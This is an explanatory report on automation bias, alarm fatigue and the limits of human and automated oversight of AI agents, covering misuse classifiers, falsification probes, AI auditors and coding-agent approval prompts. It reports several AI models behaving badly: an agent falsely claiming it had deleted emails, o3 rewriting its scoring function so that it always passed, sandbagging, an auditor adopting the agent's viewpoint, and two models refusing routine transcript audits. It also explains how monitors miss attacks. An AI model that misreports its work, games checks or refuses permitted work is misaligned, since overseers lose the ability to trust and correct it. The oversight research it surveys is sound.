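In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce two kinds of error: following the aid's wrong instructions and missing events it didn't announce. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either. Neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Students who were taught about both kinds of error in advance followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced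 events. Adding "always verify" to a company's alerts is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Why people stop checking

The students who followed wrong instructions may not have looked at the correct gauges, or they may have seen them and given them too little weight. To investigate this, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which they imagined flying a plane with one failing engine. The computer indicated that one engine was failing, and the gauges indicated that it was the other. Each student made 18 choices after learning how reliable the two sources were.

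On average, these students showed no preference for the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable, though some consistently leaned one way or the other. This suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the evidence. The decisions here were imaginary and made without time pressure, but the result gives designers a reason to put the evidence beside the score, equally prominent, instead of behind a link.

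*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on automation bias and complacency, also explains these errors in terms of attention. Complacency means monitoring automation too little, and it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A busy operator will look less often at the evidence behind a score that is usually right. If nothing bad happens, checking seems even less worthwhile, and the operator may have stopped by the time the score is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

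This behaviour is partly sensible. In the earlier example of 100,000 commands from coding agents, only 7 of the 98,908 unflagged commands were dangerous. An operator who assumed that every unflagged command was safe would be right more than 99.99% of the time, and nobody could check them all. It would be unfair to blame every error of omission on carelessness. Operators need some way other than the score to choose which unflagged commands to examine, because the score missed the dangerous ones.

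### When the stated confidence is wrong

A displayed confidence level is supposed to help people decide when to check an AI's answer. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of inaccurate confidence levels. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

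Only 26% of the people using an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Their rate of misuse (wrongly adopting bad advice) was 41%, compared with 28% among people whose AI stated its confidence accurately. Only 29% of the people using an underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident, and their rate of disuse (wrongly rejecting good advice) was 83%, compared with 73% when the stated confidence was accurate. The AI's help improved accuracy in all three groups, but by 11.9 percentage points when its stated confidence was accurate and by only about 7 points in the other two.

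It isn't surprising that so few people noticed, because nobody told them which answers were right. Even with an answer key, if an AI claimed 80% accuracy but was right only 70% of the time, a person would need about 140 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Operators rarely get the true answer for that many cases, so the company has to check the calibration for them.

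Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 other people, but disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and told participants after each practice question whether the answer was right. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, and people with the overconfident AI adopted less bad advice. But they trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the good ones. Overall, the extra information did not significantly improve their results.

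A warning that a score "tends to run high" may just make operators more sceptical of everything the system reports. It would be better to correct the score before displaying it, for example with the temperature adjustment that Hu applied to guard models.

Showing people an AI's confidence can also make them reject good advice, even when that confidence is accurate. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people guessed from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI with well-calibrated confidence gave advice on each case. People who saw its confidence made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) but more when it was right (under-reliance) than people who saw only its advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

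The arithmetic shows why reducing over-reliance may not help overall. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 cases and right on 15, so:

Share of wrong decisions = (5 × over-reliance + 15 × under-reliance) ÷ 20

If an AI is right 75% of the time, and over-reliance on it falls by 30 percentage points but under-reliance rises by 10, the person makes as many mistakes as before. A general loss of trust causes more mistakes when the AI is more accurate. A company might still accept this trade-off if it cares far more about dangerous misses than about needless interruptions.

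In the same study, people who judged their own accuracy poorly also tended to show more over-reliance and more under-reliance. In a later experiment, Ma and colleagues used exercises to help people judge their own accuracy better. The exercises improved people's decisions and reduced under-reliance, but not over-reliance. The participants were members of the public doing a low-stakes task, so the effects may differ in size for trained operators.

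### Wrong advice for clinicians and traffic controllers

Wrong AI output can mislead trained professionals too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023, JAMA) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose invented patients hospitalized with breathing failure. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and were right 73% of the time without AI help. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points.

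Some clinicians also saw an image explanation, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. This could have revealed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, but their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. The small difference from the group without explanations could easily be due to chance. Having independent evidence, as these clinicians did, doesn't guarantee that people will use it well.

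The results were less discouraging in an experiment on traffic control near Grenoble, France. In *An Integrated and Scalable Platform for Proactive Event-Driven Traffic Management* (2017), Kibangou, Artikis and colleagues had 24 people use two versions of a dashboard to make decisions about congestion and how fast to let cars onto a motorway. The automated advice was right 20%, 50% or 80% of the time.

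Participants made about 92% of decisions correctly when the advice was most reliable, and no more than 85% at the two lower levels. Bad advice therefore seems to have hurt accuracy, but people compensated for much of it, because they would have done far worse if they had always followed the advice that was right 20% of the time. The redesigned dashboard cut the average decision time from about 14 seconds to 10.5, and its median usability rating rose from 49 to 69 out of 100. But Kibangou and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the two dashboards, so we can't tell whether the faster one also helped people notice bad advice.

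### Supervising agents that seem to have succeeded

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured both speed and accuracy. They studied Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its usual display lists the agent's actions alongside screenshots. The researchers built a clearer version that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. These symbols followed the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met got a green check mark.

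Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight of the agent's answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old one. The detailed results imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain of two came entirely from fewer rejections of correct answers.

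When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the conspicuous green check marks contributed to the higher confidence. The study had only 12 participants, so the estimates are very uncertain, and the true effect on accuracy could range from a moderate loss to a large gain. The study is a good reason not to treat speed or confidence as evidence of better oversight, but it can't show that clearer displays generally fail.

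In an earlier test of the usual display, one participant had the agent order food from a restaurant's website. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. The operators at Three Mile Island trusted the valve light in much the same way.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people miss an agent's mistakes. They had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the tests shown on the screen in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a "silent defect", a mistake that those tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Much like an all-clear on a dashboard, a pass was accurate about what the tests checked but easy to read as a guarantee.

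Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when participants left the defect in place and 4.30 when they fixed it, so a manager could hardly have used these ratings to decide whose work needed checking.

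Most participants did try to check the code, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect.

| How far the checking went | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---:|
| Did something beyond running the tests provided | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, reading a transcript to check a low deception score may not help unless the operator knows what would contradict the score, such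 as a file showing that the assistant had the correct information.

Between the two rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, but didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Their confidence barely changed.

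A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the attention-based explanation, in which each success makes checking seem less necessary. However, the lower figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues regard the result as suggestive. The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since people fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

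Outside the laboratory, some developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found this in interviews with 17 experienced users of software agents, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review and aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of them worked at one technology company, so the interviews do not show how common the habit is.

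### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that people can resist a wrong score comes from a child-welfare hotline in the United States. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation, and a software tool shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, a fault caused the tool to miscalculate some information about families' past contact with child welfare, so some displayed scores were wrong.

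*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared the workers' decisions with the scores that the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed after the agency introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it altogether.

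The workers could still see the correct family history in the agency's data system. They may not have known that the software was faulty, but a conflict between a score and the records would have been reason enough to doubt the score. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, workers also used their experience and outside information to refer some calls for investigation despite low scores.

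This evidence has an advantage over most of the experiments because the decisions were real and mattered a great deal. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that call workers might behave differently with hypothetical calls in a laboratory. But the study covers only one tool and one kind of fault. It shows that workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. It does not show that they caught every wrong score or that each override was best for the child.

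### What separates the cases

The call workers had independent information, but so did the students in the flight simulator and the clinicians with the biased AI. One likely difference is whether people had to use that information anyway. Call workers normally consult a family's history as part of the job, whereas students whose aid announced most events had little reason to watch the gauges except to catch the aid's mistakes. Busy people tend to drop that kind of checking first. This suggests that operators should use some of the evidence in their own work before they see the score. That would not be a complete solution, because Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues both asked people for an initial answer before showing them the AI's advice and still found inappropriate reliance.

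The information also has to be good enough to show that the score is wrong. If the fault had corrupted the family records as well as the score, the call workers would have had much less to check the score against. People can explain away even good evidence, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe.

Experience with the work itself seems to help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents showed no such relationship. A company might therefore get better oversight from someone who understands databases than from someone who has merely used the monitoring product for a long time. But the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were professionals,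 and the biased AI still misled them.

The effect of **time** is harder to judge. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would help people find one. Still, an operator with a queue of approval prompts sometimes has only a few seconds, which isn't enough to construct a good test or read a long transcript.

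Without **authority to override** a score, operators have to follow it even when they recognise that it is wrong. The call workers could contradict the tool, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. Formal authority may not be enough if managers discourage its use, as some did in Poland's employment offices. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the call workers' autonomy reduced the harm from the miscalculated scores. This is plausible, but they did not compare these workers with others who had less authority.

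None of these studies varied all four conditions separately, so they can't show which matters most. The call workers differed from the students in almost every respect, including how serious a mistake would be. An experiment could partly answer that question by giving trained operators the same wrong scores while changing only whether they could see the underlying evidence, how long they had to decide, or whether they needed permission to disagree.

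## What happens when most alerts are false?

Most alerts in the earlier Watcher example were false because dangerous commands were rare, and monitors that look for harmful conversations have the same problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a method that Anthropic uses to look for misuse of its Claude models. After each reply, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this "self-assessment" flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

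Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are truly harmful. At those rates, reviewers would receive 78 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so precision would be about 7%. The general formula is:

Precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With sensitivity fixed at 78%, it gives these results.

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
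|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 99% |

Reducing false positives helps the person answering the alerts far more than improving detection does. Even if self-assessment caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision would rise only from 7% to 9%.

Both of Anthropic's figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier caught only 80% of truly harmful conversations and self-assessment caught none of the others, true sensitivity would be 62%. Neither figure reflects mistakes the two models share. But some of the "false" alerts may be real problems that the stronger classifier missed. Self-assessment did better on conversations the stronger classifier rated high priority, flagging 94% of them.

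Low precision can be acceptable when the harm is serious. If each conversation takes five minutes to read, checking all 1,077 alerts would take about 90 hours, or 70 minutes for each harmful conversation found. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a planned attack, but too much for a rude joke. This estimate holds only if reviewers read the thousandth alert as carefully as the first.

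### Many chances to be wrong

Long tasks make false alerts more likely, because the software scores an agent at every turn. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or tidying a mailbox, and put them under pressure, for example with a message from a supposed authority. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance without deleting any emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. An AI judge compared the agents' reports with records of their actions and labelled false claims like this one "falsification".

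The researchers then trained a probe to detect falsification. They replayed the transcripts through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's internal activity. The probe therefore measures how GLM-4.7-Flash processes a transcript, not what was happening inside the agent that wrote it.

The probe's AUROC was 0.979, so it would score a random run with a falsification above a random run without one about 98% of the time. But AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, and the probe did much worse at the ones an operator has to use, which are high enough that few harmless turns reach them.

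| False-positive rate per turn | Runs with a falsification detected | Harmless 16-turn runs with a false alert | Harmless 50-turn runs with a false alert |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 15% | 39% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 28% | 64% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% | 92% |

The runs in the study averaged 16 turns. The last two columns are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that turns are independent. If each turn has a 2% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. In practice, false alerts probably cluster, because a probe that misclassifies one turn of a role-play is likely to misclassify the next, so fewer runs would be affected than calculated. The detection rates are also rough because there were only 37 positive runs. The true rate at the strictest threshold could plausibly be from 10% to 34%.

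To estimate precision, we also need to know how often agents misreport their work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) found severe cases of agents overselling their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If 20 of 1,000 sixteen-turn runs contain a falsification, then at the 2% threshold the probe would detect about 11 of them and raise false alerts in about 271 other runs. Only 4% of the runs with alerts would contain a falsification, even though the probe's AUROC looks nearly perfect.

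### Crying wolf

Psychologists call the loss of trust that follows false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which volunteers were warned of an electric shock that never came. When the warning was repeated, they showed weaker physical signs of fear.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how people respond to unreliable alarms. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if 25% of their alarms were true, they responded to about 25% of them. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or hardly any.

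Matching the response rate to the share of true alerts is a poor strategy for an operator who can't tell true alerts from false ones. An operator who did this with the 1,077 self-assessment alerts would open about 78 of them, and only five or six of those would be real. The operator would miss more than 70 of the 78 harmful conversations the monitor had caught. Showing a short explanation of each alert in the list should help, because operators could see some of the evidence before choosing which alerts to open.

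Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert appears, from reliance, which means continuing other work when there is no alert. (Ma and colleagues used "over-reliance" more broadly.) An operator may comply too little and rely too much at the same time, by closing alerts unread while assuming everything without an alert is safe.

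In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested this distinction with people flying simulated drones. They expected false alarms to reduce compliance and missed events to reduce reliance. If the two effects were separate, a designer could accept many false alarms in exchange for few misses, and operators could still relax while the system was silent.

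A later experiment with 32 students suggests that the effects overlap. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, but an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. People who had learned to distrust the alarms apparently also stopped trusting the absence of an alarm, and went back to watching the gauges themselves. That might be a healthy response in a simulator with a few gauges, but an operator responsible for 100,000 conversations cannot practically monitor them all.

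False alarms don't always have this effect on professionals. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied collision warnings at five US air traffic control centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones. Controllers often dealt with a conflict before the warning appeared because they were already watching the aircraft. The call workers who resisted wrong risk scores were in a similar position.

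### Hospital monitors

Hospitals provide the most evidence from real workplaces. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients at a Californian hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. About 380,000 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

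The 88.8% applies only to those heart-rhythm alarms, which are among the most serious. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure whether nurses responded to them more slowly or whether any patient was harmed as a result. Their study shows that the conditions for alarm fatigue exist on a large scale.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these needless alarms there had been in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next alarm. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but it could also be good judgement, since a nurse who has just seen that a child is well and a sensor is loose has reason not to hurry.

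Evidence of harm is weaker. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and patients died in 80 of them. Reporting was voluntary, so there were probably many more incidents. The causes included alarms that staff had switched off, set wrongly or couldn't hear, so the reports can't show how many patients would have lived if there had been fewer false alarms.

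Tornado warnings provide rare evidence linking false alarms to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths than otherwise expected. This suggests that the cry-wolf effect also occurs outside the laboratory. The finding is a correlation, though they adjusted for other differences between the tornadoes and places, and it concerns householders who hear a few warnings a year rather than people who monitor dashboards.

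### Coding agents that ask permission

An approval prompt is a kind of alert, and an agent that asks before each risky-looking command can produce hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users check the commands, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them if 99 of every 100 were safe.

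In an Anthropic experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

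The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so having a person read every prompt in addition to using the classifier would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

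Anthropic has a clear interest in this result. It published the figures to justify making auto mode the default, and customers use its product more when it can run for hours without stopping. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they worked in a test environment where a deleted database would not have hurt them. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. The decline over a session may also be partly due to differences between testers, if those who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. But 13.6% is so low that these problems would have to be very large to make manual approval look good.

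Users also find ways to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so a company that relies on prompts as a safeguard may not have that safeguard in those sessions.

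Users do reject other kinds of request. They turn down 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay attention when a question is worth answering. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which is easier if the agent hasn't already asked them about dozens of harmless commands.

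### AI auditors

If people can't read everything, another AI system could read it for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this when it investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of words long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 analysing them with AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) starts from this case and tests how often such auditors are right.

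Researchers tested several models as auditors on agent transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had already labelled misbehaviour. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score on a task. In one case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that measured its performance so that it always passed. The auditors also caught around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. But most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told the models to do it and then edited the instruction out of the models' reasoning.

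A 5% false-positive rate is high for routine monitoring. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour and an auditor catches 98% of them. It would find 1,960 real cases and raise 4,900 false alarms, so 29% of its alerts would be right. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a November 2026 report on what appears to be the same study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, or 40% precision.

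Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for the auditor's known errors:

Estimated base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.86% of transcripts, and the formula correctly estimates that (0.0686 − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05), or 2.0%, contain misbehaviour. The formula works only if the false-positive rate is accurate. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 6.86% would mean that only 0.9% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. A small change in the auditor's error rate could therefore look like a large change in the agents' behaviour.

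Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts at all. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have solved this. A dashboard should show such refusals as missing data, not as all-clears.

### What fewer alerts cost

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alerts, but it can also cause a monitor to miss many more falsifications. In *AgentDecept*, halving a probe's false-positive rate per turn, from 2% to 1%, cut the number of falsifications it detected from 21 to 7. No threshold gives this probe both few false alerts and few misses.

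A second, slower check can achieve a better trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first filter that makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags a command, the same model reviews the command using step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real commands that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Those rates would produce the following results for 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous.

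| | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First filter only | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |

Each additional miss spares users about 800 false alarms, which seems worthwhile unless the missed command destroys something irreplaceable. The test included only 52 dangerous commands, so the true miss rate could be well above or below 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the command as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not approved overwriting its history.

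Auto mode also keeps most of the remaining false alarms from reaching the user. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task, and the user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually adds just a few seconds of computing. However, the user may not hear about a dangerous attempt until much later, if at all.

Grouping alerts can help because serious misuse often involves many conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. According to the site, this method uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer.

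Suppose a harmless account has 50 conversations a day and each has a 1% chance of a false flag. If one flag is enough to send the account for review, reviewers will see it on 39% of days. If it takes three, they will see it on only 1.4% of days. But requiring three flags also lowers the chance of review for an account with one harmful conversation among the 50, from at least 78% to only 7%. The rule can therefore catch large-scale fraud but will usually miss a person who asks one dangerous question. It also works less well if false flags cluster. For example, a novelist whose plots keep setting off the classifier could reach three flags every day.

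Waiting until night means nobody stops the harm while it is happening. But 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks immediately reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each block which wording to avoid.

Another form of grouping is to add up weaker signs of trouble within one task, but its value can depend on the kind of task. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a rule that flags an agent after one "malicious" action or three "suspicious" ones. The three-suspicions part added eight correct detections and one false alarm on one set of tasks, but two correct detections and five false alarms on another. A company that tuned such a rule on its old tasks could find it harmful on new ones.

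One way to handle false alerts is to rank all alerts for human review without removing any. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) does this with a monitor's alarms, leaves the monitor's original decisions in force, and warns that a high rank doesn't certify an alarm as safe. But if reviewers have time for only 200 of 1,077 alerts, they will miss any real cases among the other 877, even though the dashboard lists those cases as detected.

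### Second reviewers

A second reviewer adds most when it has evidence that the first lacked. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) shows what can happen when it has no such evidence. An AI auditor reviewed the work of a chain of AI agents and had to name the agent responsible for any defect. Its instructions said that there might be no defect and that reporting none would then be correct. The auditor mostly repeated other agents' accusations. It blamed an agent in 62.6% of cases where the work was sound but one of the agents had raised a false alarm, compared with only 40.4% of cases where there was a defect.

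METR's investigators noticed a related problem in which one of their AI analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Anthropic's auto mode classifier reduces this risk because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations. Watcher's second model, by contrast, receives the first model's assessment. A company could test whether this affects the second model's scores by hiding the assessment for a sample of commands and comparing the results.

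A second human reviewer can investigate alerts further, and some hospitals employ remote nurses to screen them before they reach the bedside. But reviewers first need a way to reduce the number of alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic did this after discovering that contractors had been using its models without the usual safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the chats for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

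Sorting transcripts by origin cut the reading by more than 90%, but it relied on the assumption that people with a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous biology had no other reason. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, and that a role testing the models' defences would have been enough. A random sample of 30 test transcripts contained no misuse, but that result would not be surprising even if up to about a tenth of the others did.

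### Limits from industrial control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants had this problem decades ago. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. The industry has since developed guidelines with numerical targets, including the American standard ISA-18.2. The standard's main targets for each operator are roughly as follows:

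| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average load | About 150 alarms a day is likely to be acceptable; about 300 is the most an operator can manage |
| Average per ten minutes | About one; at most two |
| Floods | More than ten alarms in no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

A nurse with two of the intensive-care beds that Drew and colleagues studied would hear 374 alarms a day, which is above even the upper limit. Self-assessment at the rates above would produce about 10,770 alerts a day for an AI company with a million daily conversations. Limiting each position to 150 alerts a day would require 72 reviewers on duty at all times. Even that may be too few, because a reviewer may have to read a long transcript, while a plant operator can often judge an alarm from a few gauges.

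If the company could staff only ten positions, it would have to drop 86% of the alerts. Dropping them at random would also lose 86% of the real cases. If the company dropped the lowest-priority alerts instead, it might miss few of the worst cases, depending on how good the priority scores are. ISA-18.2 doesn't resolve this problem, because its targets limit how many alarms an operator gets, not how many are false. A company could meet every target with 150 false alarms a day. The targets are also based more on experience in plants than on experiments, so they are only a sensible starting point for AI dashboards.

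The standard's definition of an alarm may be more useful than its numbers. An alarm has to indicate a problem "requiring a timely response" from the operator. Before engineers add one, they write down what could go wrong, what the operator should do about it and how much time there is. Judging by Rao and colleagues' workshops, some dashboard alerts would fail this test. An alert with no planned response belongs in a log that somebody samples every week. This will delay the discovery of some real problems, so the company has to decide in advance which ones can wait a week.

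## When have displayed scores improved decisions?

The most direct way to test whether a displayed score helps is to show it for some cases, hide it for others and compare the results. Researchers have rarely done this outside the laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, a randomised trial in a court and experiments on people using chatbots. None of the people studied operated an AI safety dashboard, but they too had to decide whether to act on a displayed number or warning.

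### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

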